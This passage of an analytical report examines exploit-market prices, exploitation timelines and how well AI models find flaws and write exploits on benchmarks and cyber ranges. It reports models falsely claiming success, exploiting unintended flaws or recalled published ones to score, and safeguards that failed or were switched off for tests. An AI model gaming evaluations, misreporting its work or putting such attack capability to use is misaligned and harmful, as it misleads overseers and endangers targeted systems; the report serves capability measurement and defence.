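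| Exploit for a known flaw in Windows | Criminals | $2,367 on average | Allodi, 2010–17 |
| Exploit for a known flaw in Flash | Criminals | $569 on average | Allodi, 2010–17 |
| Rental of an exploit kit | Criminals | $150–2,000, median $400 | Allodi, 2010–17 |
| Report of a flaw, through a bug-bounty platform | Software companies | $300–650 on average | Ablon and Bogart, 2017 |

The two Flash prices differ by a factor of at least 50. Allodi's average covers only eight exploits, and the secret ones may have been better made, but the gap is so large that secrecy must explain much of it. Buyers pay more for a zero-day because no target has a fix.

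These prices are all about a decade old, and Flash no longer exists, so they are more useful for comparing kinds of exploit than for estimating what one costs today.

### Why attackers keep using old exploits

Most of an exploit's cost comes before the first attack. If an exploit costs $30,000 to make and each attack costs another $50 (an invented figure), attacking one target costs $30,050, but attacking 1,000 costs $80 per target. An attacker with a working exploit therefore has little reason to pay for another until the first stops working on enough targets.

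The forum's trade fits this pattern. A new exploit for a given company's software typically appeared about six months after the last one. Of the 83 exploits that Allodi could date, 28 were repackaged versions of exploits already on sale. Kit sellers were especially slow to adopt new flaws. When a kit introduced an exploit to the market, the flaw had typically been public for 294 days. But they were getting faster, as the age of the flaws in newly offered exploits fell by roughly 30% a year.

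Old flaws are still useful to attackers. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of Garrity's half-year study, breaks down the 495 newly exploited flaws by age. For 148 of them (30%), the first evidence of an attack came more than a year after the flaw's publication, and for 55 it came more than four years after. Some of these attacks may have started earlier without anyone noticing.

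Attackers also reuse zero-days as n-days, after the flaws are disclosed. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, reported that most of the flaws attackers used most often in 2023 had started as zero-days. Their advisory, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024), adds that attackers have the most success in the two years after disclosure, before too many victims have installed the fix. For example, at least two groups exploited a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before Microsoft released a patch, and three more did so afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). Many later attackers can thus use one group's discovery, and a count of zero-day attacks alone would miss them.

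### Why most public exploits are of little use

Anyone can download exploit code for thousands of flaws. VulnCheck counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the flaws catalogued in 2025 (Bettini, 2026, *VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report Separates Real-World Exploitation Activity from Theoretical Vulnerability Risk*). By the end of the year, it knew of attacks using only about 420 of that year's flaws, or roughly 1%. Even if all 420 had public exploits, about 96% of the flaws with exploit code had no known attack.

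The number of flaws with an exploit in the year they were published rose by 16.5%, partly because people used AI to generate demonstration code. *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, 2026) describes much of that code as non-functional or fake. A third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware groups were known to have used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so those groups must have written their own exploits or got them privately.

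Even genuine demonstration code usually does less than an attacker needs. It is meant to prove that a flaw exists, and making the program crash or freeze is often enough. A functional exploit has to achieve the full effect the flaw allows, such as running the attacker's code. Turning a crash into a functional exploit can be the hardest part of exploit development.

In *Expected Exploitability*, Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model to predict which flaws will get a functional exploit. Severity scores are usually fixed early, but this model updates its estimate as people publish technical write-ups, demonstration code and social media posts. It also analyses the demonstration code, whereas earlier models mostly checked only whether any existed. If triggering a flaw takes complicated code, a full exploit will probably be complicated too.

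The researchers tested the model on a dataset of 103,137 flaws. A month after disclosure, 86% of the flaws it flagged had a functional exploit on record or later got one, compared with 49% for the existing methods. The records are imperfect because a secret exploit looks the same as one that doesn't exist. However, the model did almost as well in a test where evidence for 20% of the exploits was missing.

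In the dataset, functional exploits appear to be much more common than attacks. IBM and the security company Tenable alone rated 28,009 flaws, roughly a quarter of those studied, as having a functional exploit, whereas attackers use a few per cent of flaws at most. The ratings may be generous, but if even half are right, most working exploits are never used in a known attack, and a test that counts the exploits a model can write will overstate the danger, much as counting flaws does.

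Some public exploit code does lead to harm. Suciu and colleagues mention a 2018 Windows flaw that attackers exploited within two days of someone publishing a demonstration.

### Why measures of speed disagree

If exploits are getting cheaper to write, attackers should be using new flaws sooner. Published measures of how soon they do so differ widely.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average used | Result |
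|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2025 | Release of the patch | First exploitation | Mean | −7 days |
| Garrity, first half of 2026 | Publication of the CVE | First evidence of exploitation | Median | 80 days |
| Rapid7, 2025 | Publication of the CVE | Addition to CISA's list | Median | 5 days |
| Rapid7, 2025 | Publication of the CVE | Addition to CISA's list | Mean | 28.5 days |

Mandiant's figure is an estimate from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). It is negative because an attack before the patch counts as negative days. Zero-days can make up most of Mandiant's sample. They were 97 of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that it analysed, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. In VulnCheck's much broader list for early 2026, only 23% of the flaws had evidence of exploitation by the day they were published.

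The samples also differ in whether they include older flaws. Mandiant's 2023 analysis covered flaws disclosed that year, so it could not include one that attackers first used in 2025. VulnCheck groups flaws of any age by when evidence of exploitation first appears, which makes its median longer.

The choice of average matters too. Suppose attackers used seven flaws 25 days before the patch and three flaws 35 days after it. The mean is −7 days, or a week before the patch, although no attack happened around that time. In Rapid7's data, a few slow cases make the mean almost six times the median.

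A negative mean is therefore poor evidence that attackers write exploits quickly. A spy agency that uses one flaw for a year before anyone notices pulls the mean down sharply, even if the agency took months to write the exploit. For flaws that nobody exploited before the patch, the time from patch to first attack would be better evidence of how quickly attackers write exploits.

Mandiant, VulnCheck and Rapid7 all report that exploitation has sped up, but they also disagree about when and by how much. Mandiant's mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and −7 in 2025. But *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that timing barely changed between 2024 and 2025, and VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days to 80 only in the first half of 2026. Rapid7's median fell from 8.5 days to 5 during 2025 (Rapid7, 2026). Zero-days explain part of Mandiant's fall. Its mean dropped from 32 days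 in 2021–22 to 5 in 2023 because, according to Help Net Security, attackers exploited far more zero-days than n-days in 2023 and used n-days sooner after disclosure. It is unclear how much zero-days contributed to the later fall, since *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

Faster exploit development is worth money to an attacker who uses n-days. If defenders patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days (again an invented rate), about 98% are still vulnerable after one day and about 60% after 22 days, the median development time in the RAND data. Cutting development from 22 days to one would therefore give the attacker about 60% more targets and save three weeks' pay.

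### Reaching victims and cashing out

An attacker earns nothing from an exploit until it reaches a vulnerable machine. Sellers of exploit kits charged for delivery too, and some supplied web visitors whose computers were likely to have the flaws the kit exploited. Allodi found much livelier discussion of kits than of single exploits, which buyers had to deploy themselves.

Criminals now often split the work between groups. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes groups that break into many organisations and then sell the access or pass it on to others, who steal data or demand a ransom. Of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, 30% began with an earlier break-in of this kind, up from 15% the year before. The median time between the first break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs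 the second group's software during the break-in.

A ransomware group can therefore avoid the cost of exploits altogether, but it still has to do the later work. Victims with good backups can refuse to pay, so attackers find and destroy the backups, and they try to take over the systems that control staff accounts. Spying takes patience instead, and the espionage intrusions that Mandiant investigated went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. Cheaper exploits don't reduce the work or patience that these attacks require.

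### Counting the cost of an AI-made exploit

Counting only the successful run understates an AI system's cost per exploit. Suppose each run uses $200 of computing and one in 50 produces a working exploit. The computing cost per working exploit is then $10,000. Suppose the model also wrongly reports success in nine other runs, and an expert paid RAND's figure of $805 a day needs a day to check each of the ten claims. Checking adds $8,050, which brings the total to $18,050, about 90 times the cost of the successful run. This example is hypothetical, but the flood of broken AI-generated code in 2025 shows that false claims of success are a real expense.

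The effort needed to check a result depends on the skill. A developer can often test an exploit automatically by running it against a copy of the target and seeing whether it gets in. A suspected flaw is harder to confirm because many crashes have no security consequences, so even a flaw that was easy to find may take an expert a long time to check. When an agent attacks a real company, the most serious risk is that a failed attempt alerts the defenders, and the computing bill doesn't include that risk. It is absent on a cyber range, which the agent can restart as often as its operator likes.

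A fair comparison also has to count failures the same way for people and AI. RAND's $29,900 excludes failed human projects, so an AI figure that includes every failed run will make AI look more expensive relative to people than it is. Rodriguez and colleagues propose testing how far AI lowers the cost of each attack phase, and that test depends on getting such comparisons right.

### Who would a cheaper exploit change?

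Governments and their contractors could already afford exploits. Ablon and Bogart concluded that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. Lower prices might still change how these attackers behave. An attacker with a single $100,000 exploit saves it for important targets, because each use risks exposing it. With twenty cheap exploits, the same attacker can also target journalists or small suppliers.

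At the other end, criminals attack whoever is vulnerable. Years ago they could already rent an exploit kit for $400, and stolen passwords give them another way in. Rapid7 attributed 43.9% of the incidents it handled in 2025 to valid accounts without multi-factor authentication, an extra check beyond the password. An attacker with a supply of such accounts won't pay much for an exploit and gains little when exploits get cheaper.

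Price seems to matter to criminals who buy exploits. In Allodi's data, when a package cost twice as much, the odds that Symantec saw its exploits in mass attacks were about half as high, after allowing for the severity of the flaw and interest on the forum. This could mean high prices deter buyers. But sellers may also charge more for exploits that suit quiet, targeted attacks, which would not appear in Symantec's records.

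The largest change would probably come in attacks on less common software. If an attacker expects to earn $100 per target after other costs, a $30,000 exploit pays only when at least 300 targets run the product. At $3,000 it needs 30 targets, and at $300 it needs three. Specialised business software has had some protection because few criminals could recover the cost of attacking it. Cheap exploit development would remove much of that protection, and would most help attackers who already know how to profit from a break-in but could not justify paying for an exploit. Some ransomware groups can already justify that expense. In VulnCheck's data, 56.4% of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware were first discovered through zero-day attacks, although the ransomware groups did not necessarily carry out the first attack.

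## How good are AI systems at finding flaws and writing exploits?

The best AI models can turn many known flaws, including some in current browsers and operating systems, into working exploits. They also find new flaws. Researchers know much more about how well models write exploits than about how well they find flaws, because most tests identify the flaw for the model.

### Four common tests

Researchers measure these skills with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. AI developers have relied on four in particular.

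| Benchmark | Flaws | What the model gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 in open-source programs | Source code and a short description of the flaw | An input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one |
| CVE-Bench | 40 in web applications | A running application, with or without a description of the flaw | Any of eight kinds of harm, such as stealing files or logging in as the administrator |
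| ExploitGym | 898 in ordinary programs, a browser component and the Linux kernel | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Running code without permission by means of that flaw |
| ExploitBench | 41 in a browser component | Source code, a description and the official fix | Partial credit for each of 16 steps, full credit for running code |

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses flaws from a Google service that automatically tests open-source programs. A typical description of a flaw is 24 words long and gives details such as its type, cause and rough location. GPT-5 had the best result in the paper's own tests, scoring 22% on a sample of 300 flaws. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 83.1%, compared with 66.6% for the company's earlier Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

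*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could exploit web flaws with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. The best team of agents exploited 13% of them, with five attempts at each. Less than a year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on 34 of the benchmark's 40 tasks, according to the score history in *CyberEvolver* (2026). OpenAI has since retired the benchmark because the best models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them.

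*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. It gave each model two hours per flaw, with the usual defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Mythos Preview therefore wrote about ten times as many exploits as Opus 4.6, although its CyberGym score was only a quarter higher. When the researchers repeated each model's solved tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. Two hours may be too short to show what the strongest models can do. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks when the researchers extended the limit to six hours.

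*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models with the normal defences on. All the flaws it used are in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge, and Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a full exploit for one of them. The eight publicly available models reached the faulty code on nearly every task and often caused a crash. In the main test, Mythos Preview managed to run its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws, and the publicly available models did so on none. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) puts that total at 21 after adding runs in which the software prompted the model to keep going or wrap up.

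Some of these exploits were unusually good. For one flaw, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known ones worked only some of the time. Lee and an earlier exploit's author had discussed the same plan but dismissed it as too complex. Making exploits reliable is a commercially valuable skill, since reliability problems had delayed the two slowest exploits in RAND's records by years.

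The scoring rules affect the results as much as the choice of flaws does. A model that could crash every program but do nothing more would score 100% on CyberGym and zero on ExploitGym. On ExploitBench it would score 31%, because reaching and triggering the flaw account for five of the 16 steps.

GPT-5.5's successful runs in ExploitGym cost about $23 each. With failures included, its 898 runs cost an estimated $31,000, or $259 per success. The cost rises to about $1,500 per flaw, plus the cost of the repeat runs, if we count only the 21 flaws that it also exploited with defences on. By RAND's figures, the human labour to write one exploit for a flaw already found cost about $12,700. The comparison favours the model, which started with an input that triggered the flaw and only had to succeed on a test machine. Even so, it suggests that exploits for known flaws have become much cheaper.

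### Finding flaws without a hint

Three of the four benchmarks normally supply the flaw, so a high score shows what a model can do after someone else has found it. CyberGym also has a much harder version that omits the flaw's description. In 2025, GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9.4% of the flaws with a description and 3.5% without. The 3.5% score somewhat understates the model's ability to find flaws, because finding a different real flaw earned no credit.

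Wang, Shi and colleagues also had two models search the latest versions of 431 projects for previously unknown flaws. GPT-4.1 found seven and GPT-5 found 22. GPT-5 had also done better on the main benchmark, and the researchers took the matching order as evidence that CyberGym scores reflect real-world ability. This is weak evidence, because two models would finish in the same order on two tests half the time by chance.

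CVE-Bench is the exception among the four because OpenAI ran it without descriptions of the flaws or source code, so GPT-5.3-Codex had to find a weakness in each application before exploiting it. However, the flaws had been public since the spring of 2024, and a model trained later could have read about them. The agents tested in 2025 also gained little from the descriptions. With five attempts each, they exploited five of the 40 flaws when given the description and four without it.

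ExploitGym accidentally produced some evidence that models can find flaws. Models often ran code by exploiting a different flaw from the one they were given, which the scoring rule counted as failure. Mythos Preview did this 69 times and GPT-5.5 did it 90 times. Usually the model came across a more useful flaw near the original. In a few cases it concluded that the original was unexploitable and searched the program for another. The models may have memorized some of these flaws in training.

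Counting these cases narrows the gap between the two best models. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 31% when only the intended flaw counted (157 against 120), but by 8% when any flaw did (226 against 210). Real attackers don't care which flaw they use, so the smaller gap is arguably the better guide to how much each model would help them. With defences on, though, Mythos Preview exploited more than twice as many of the intended flaws as GPT-5.5 did.

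### Epoch AI's combined index

In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index to check whether Mythos Preview was as large an advance as Anthropic had suggested. Such an index places all models on one scale of ability, even if they took different tests.

Raw scores are hard to compare partly because they bunch together near the top. If a model's odds of solving a task rise tenfold, a score of 50% becomes 91%, but a score of 95% becomes only 99.5%. Faulty tasks also make scores harder to compare. Epoch AI judged that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, so it treated 95% as the maximum score. It used 65% for ExploitGym, whose paper estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws could give an attacker control. On that basis, Mythos Preview's 157 successes were about 27% of the maximum.

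The index had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The model Anthropic gave its partners in April was therefore about as capable as the trend predicted for November. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Some commentators had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI attributes the confusion to some testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and to many of the tests in those first comparisons being nearly saturated.

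Most of the fifteen benchmarks measure exploit development, and Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large improvement in that skill. But the index also reflects other skills. One benchmark is about defence, and some of Mythos Preview's biggest gains came on cyber ranges, which also test orchestration. Another large gain came on SCONE-bench, which tests discovery as well as exploitation because the model must find a flaw in a program that holds cryptocurrency and then steal the money in a simulation. Cheng and colleagues ran 12 recent cases of this kind. Mythos Preview solved all of them and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model, although 12 cases are too few to measure the gap precisely.

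The seven months are therefore good evidence of a jump in attacking ability, probably mostly in exploit development, but they can't establish a similar jump in finding flaws. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it had to look at what happened when companies used the model.

### Project Glasswing and the cost of searching

Anthropic's Project Glasswing let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to secure their own software before a wider release. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations published each month. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected further growth because publication lags behind discovery.

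Mozilla, one of the participants, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that also took part, said the latest models from several developers had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Both companies had received free use of the model, so they weren't neutral judges.

The rise in reported flaws could have come from more spending on searches, without a better model. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had a similar programme. If a model finds one serious flaw for every $10,000 of searching, an organisation that raises its spending from $1 million to $3.6 million will find 360 flaws instead of 100 with the same model. Epoch AI did not have the data to separate the two causes, which would require running an old model and a new one on the same code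 with the same budget and counting the confirmed flaws.

Evidence from the security start-up AISLE suggests that older models could have found some of the same flaws. The company reported that some small, freely downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, especially if the tester already knows where to look. In June AISLE also claimed that its agents were beating Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). AISLE sells AI security services, so it benefits if customers think they don't need Anthropic's most expensive model. But its argument is plausible, because running many cheap searches in parallel can make up for using a weaker model.

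The strongest evidence against a jump in AI systems' ability to find flaws comes from curl, a data-transfer program that many other programs use. Its maintainers had already run several AI tools over the code. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and made four false reports. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools.

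Epoch AI takes this to mean that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws. That is reasonable, but we would also expect this result if curl had almost no flaws left to find. A test on such clean code can't show much difference between a system that is good at finding flaws and one that is excellent.

A private Anthropic benchmark does show a difference. Models must find flaws in open-source programs and then exploit them as far as they can. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 80% for the later Mythos 5. These results point to a moderate improvement in discovery, much smaller than the tenfold increase over Opus 4.6 in ExploitGym successes.

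### Fewer false alarms

A model can also improve discovery by producing fewer false reports. Suppose a team has time to check 100 reports a week. If the share that are real rises from a fifth to four fifths, the team confirms 80 flaws a week instead of 20, even if the model spots no more flaws than before. Epoch AI thinks much of Mythos Preview's advantage comes from fewer false reports and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and curl's maintainers both praised the low number of false reports.

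Four of the five reports were wrong, which makes the praise from curl a little odd, but a maintainer can reject four reports in an afternoon. Hundreds of plausible but false reports could take weeks, so the number of false reports matters as well as their share. On code with few flaws left, a high share of even a careful model's reports will be false.

A working exploit is close to proof that a flaw is real. The ability to write exploits also helps with ranking flaws. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so they learned which minor flaws to fix.

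A failed exploit proves much less than a successful one. In the ExploitGym tests, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that a flaw couldn't be exploited. Opus 4.7 solved only seven tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6. A company that discarded every suspected flaw such a model failed to exploit would throw away some real ones. A model that gets better at writing exploits can therefore confirm more flaws, even if it gets no better at spotting suspicious code.

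A model's record of confirmed flaws depends partly on how well it writes exploits, not just on how well it finds flaws. This makes it harder to decide which skill to measure.

### Astra and the problem of remembered flaws

By September 2026, ExploitBench was too easy to measure how capable the best model was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. A model gets full credit for a flaw if it manages to run its own code in at least one of five attempts.

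OpenAI suspected that contamination (material about the test in the model's training data) had inflated the result. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given. It then got full marks by exploiting a different published flaw that it recalled. Recalling published flaws would still help an attacker whose target runs old software, but it doesn't show that Astra could have written an exploit for an unfamiliar flaw.

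OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on these and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Sol had scored 78.5% on the original benchmark. Contamination may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI describes the new results as rates of code execution, which would leave out the partial credit included in the original score, and the newer flaws may be harder. Astra found its two zero-days during this evaluation and used them to complete its exploits.

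OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on real products, without telling it about any flaws. They gave it a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. The experts supervised for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts noticed that the build it had attacked lacked some of the normal defences. They asked it to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test it found several new flaws in a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, used one to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. These tests contributed to OpenAI's decision to place Astra in its top cyber category.

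Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside test that the security company carried out with OpenAI. Its FrontierCyber suite sets 226 goals on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra achieved 86 of them and Sol achieved 34. Astra's successes included finding a new flaw in a widely used database system that let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another flaw, in a cloud database, let anyone read and change any data without logging in.

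Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI reported success against a hardened browser and operating system. The targets were different. Irregular's browser test, for example, had the sandbox switched off. The attempts may also have differed, since OpenAI let many copies of Astra work for a day or more. Together, the results suggest that Astra can defeat some well-defended products when it has a lot of time and computing power, but still fails on most difficult targets. It achieved 39% of Irregular's "Hard" goals and none of the seven "Elite" ones.

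Sol achieved 14% of the "Easy" goals, 15% of the "Medium" ones and 17% of the "Hard" ones. The difficulty labels were therefore almost no help in predicting that model's results, which is a reason for some caution about them.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests and substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the published ones. Even Opus 5 solved 22% of an updated version of ExploitGym, according to noze, and Anthropic says it didn't train that model specifically for cyber tasks. Skill at writing exploits seems to improve with general ability, so developers can't prevent it just by leaving hacking exercises out of training.

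### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Chinese developers release many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. No company can switch these models off after release, so their abilities are important for forecasting what criminals will have.

In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, according to their joint report, UK AISI / CAISI (2026). The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

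The gap was even clearer at the top of the scale, where Kimi K3 didn't run its own code on any of the 41 flaws and the leading US models did so on an average of 20. K3's score of 32% is close to the 31% a model would get for triggering every flaw and going no further, although it may have earned its marks in another combination. The institutes also found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits. By contrast, OpenAI's normal filters blocked every attempt when Wang, Schiller and colleagues turned them back on for GPT-5.5.

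Three weeks later another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly better than Mythos Preview. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, presents the CyberGym result as the state of the art in vulnerability discovery. This is misleading if the company used the standard version of the test, which gives the model a description of the flaw. The card also reports that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. If those benchmarks include ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored above roughly 49% on it, which would be a big advance on Kimi K3 but could still be far below the leading US models.

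Depending on the benchmark, the best open-weight models look either level with Mythos Preview or well behind it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 to be similar in cyber skill to Opus 4.6, which did respectably on CyberGym but could write few full exploits. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says open-weight models had been catching up, but warns that this doesn't predict whether they will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

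### Where tests still separate the best models

Comparing Astra with Sol shows which tests can still distinguish between two strong models. The table converts both models' scores into odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which makes gaps near the top of a scale easier to compare with gaps near the bottom.

| Test | What it requires | Sol | Astra | Astra's odds as a multiple of Sol's |
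|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Finding flaws in browser components | 79.1% | 85.4% | 1.5 |
| ExploitGym, updated version | Exploiting known flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% | 1.7 |
| FrontierCyber | Finding flaws, exploiting them, or both | 15.0% | 38.1% | 3.5 |
| ExploitBench, 20 newer flaws | Exploiting recent flaws with normal defences on | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.9 |
| Sandbox Bench | Finding and exploiting flaws, nearly all previously unknown | 4.5% | 45.5% | 17.5 |

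SEC-bench Pro comes closest to testing discovery alone, and it shows the smallest gap between the two models, which both already score near the top. OpenAI also found that errors in the public scoring program limited the highest possible score, and replaced part of the program. ExploitGym leaves plenty of room for higher scores, yet its gap is hardly bigger. Testing exploit development therefore doesn't guarantee a clear result, which also depends on the flaws and defences in the test.

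The two largest gaps come from small tests. Sandbox Bench has only 22 targets. Astra beat ten and Sol beat one, so the ratio of 17.5 is very imprecise. Still, the three tests with the largest gaps all use either recent flaws or real products with no planted flaw, so models can rely less on memory.

Two of those three tests mix discovery with exploitation, which makes their results hard to interpret. Sol found most of the flaws in SEC-bench Pro but beat only one target in Sandbox Bench. It may have found flaws in the other Sandbox Bench targets that it couldn't exploit, or it may be worse at finding flaws in software that researchers have written less about. A pass-or-fail score can't distinguish between the two. Irregular reports that Astra exploited several zero-days that Sol never identified, so discovery probably explains at least part of the difference on FrontierCyber. Heavier spending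 is unlikely to explain it, because Irregular also estimates that Astra's successes across Irregular's tests cost about a third as much as Sol's, assuming equal prices per unit of text.

Current tests of exploit development can still rank the best models, provided the flaws are recent and the defences are on. Tests of discovery can show that a model is good at finding flaws, but they don't reliably show which of two good models is better.

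## How far can AI agents run a whole attack in tests?

The strongest AI agents can take over a simulated company network without human help. In November 2026, one did so in all 12 attempts on the hardest test network that British government evaluators had built. No security team was trying to stop it, though. Success on such a test also takes skill at finding and exploiting flaws, as well as at running an attack.

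### How a range differs from a single challenge

ExploitBench and similar tests give an agent one flaw in one program. A cyber range gives it several connected machines and an objective, such as gaining full control of the network, and the agent must work out the steps itself. The steps depend on each other. If the only way into the fourth machine is a password stored on the third, an agent that overlooks the password gets no further, even if it could have completed the later steps. Testers also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write in one attempt. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word.

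Small differences in reliability compound over a long chain of steps. An agent with a 96% chance of completing each of 32 steps would finish all of them 27% of the time, and one with a 98% chance would finish 52% of the time. The odds are better in real ranges because an agent can usually retry a step, but a modest improvement in a model can still turn occasional success into regular success.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

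The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network, from looking around to taking full control. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

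Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three attempts in which it completed the attack. If those three reached step 32 and all ten averaged 22, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

The institute's other early range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed it at first, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure was little evidence of whether the model could attack industrial equipment.

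The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before, and this one did so after further work on a model the institute had already tested. A developer that tests only an early version can therefore underestimate what the released version can do.

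### What a larger token budget buys

Agents complete more steps of The Last Ones when they can use more tokens. The institute allowed up to 100 million per attempt, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. Recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so two models that score about the same with 10 million tokens may score very differently with 100 million.

The institute caps its separate suite of shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens. It keeps the cap low because without it the best models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate how long a task they can handle. A low cap is sensible for tracking progress over time, but the resulting scores are a poor estimate of what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

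A larger token budget helps partly because it lets an agent retry difficult steps, so it may help less in a real network, where each failed attempt could alert the defenders.

### Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute built its first cyber ranges with a planted route for the agent to find. Its newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results don't show what the public can get the models to do.

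The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and cost about $50, while its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier, took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

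At RAND's daily rate for an exploit developer, $168 pays for less than two hours of human work, and GPT-6.2 Astra had no failed runs that would have added to the cost.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the models got in by treating the network as an open research problem, testing hypotheses and building their own tools. The institute had not seen this on its ranges before. The paper also reports that a set-up mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started with a foothold. The next version will test entry from outside and movement from a foothold separately.

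Zero Energy is more realistic than The Last Ones but worse as a test of orchestration. It has no planted route, so an agent can fail because it can't find a weakness, even if it would have known what to do next. Sol may have failed for that reason, because it planned badly, or because it needed more time or tokens.

### Long scenarios compared with short tasks

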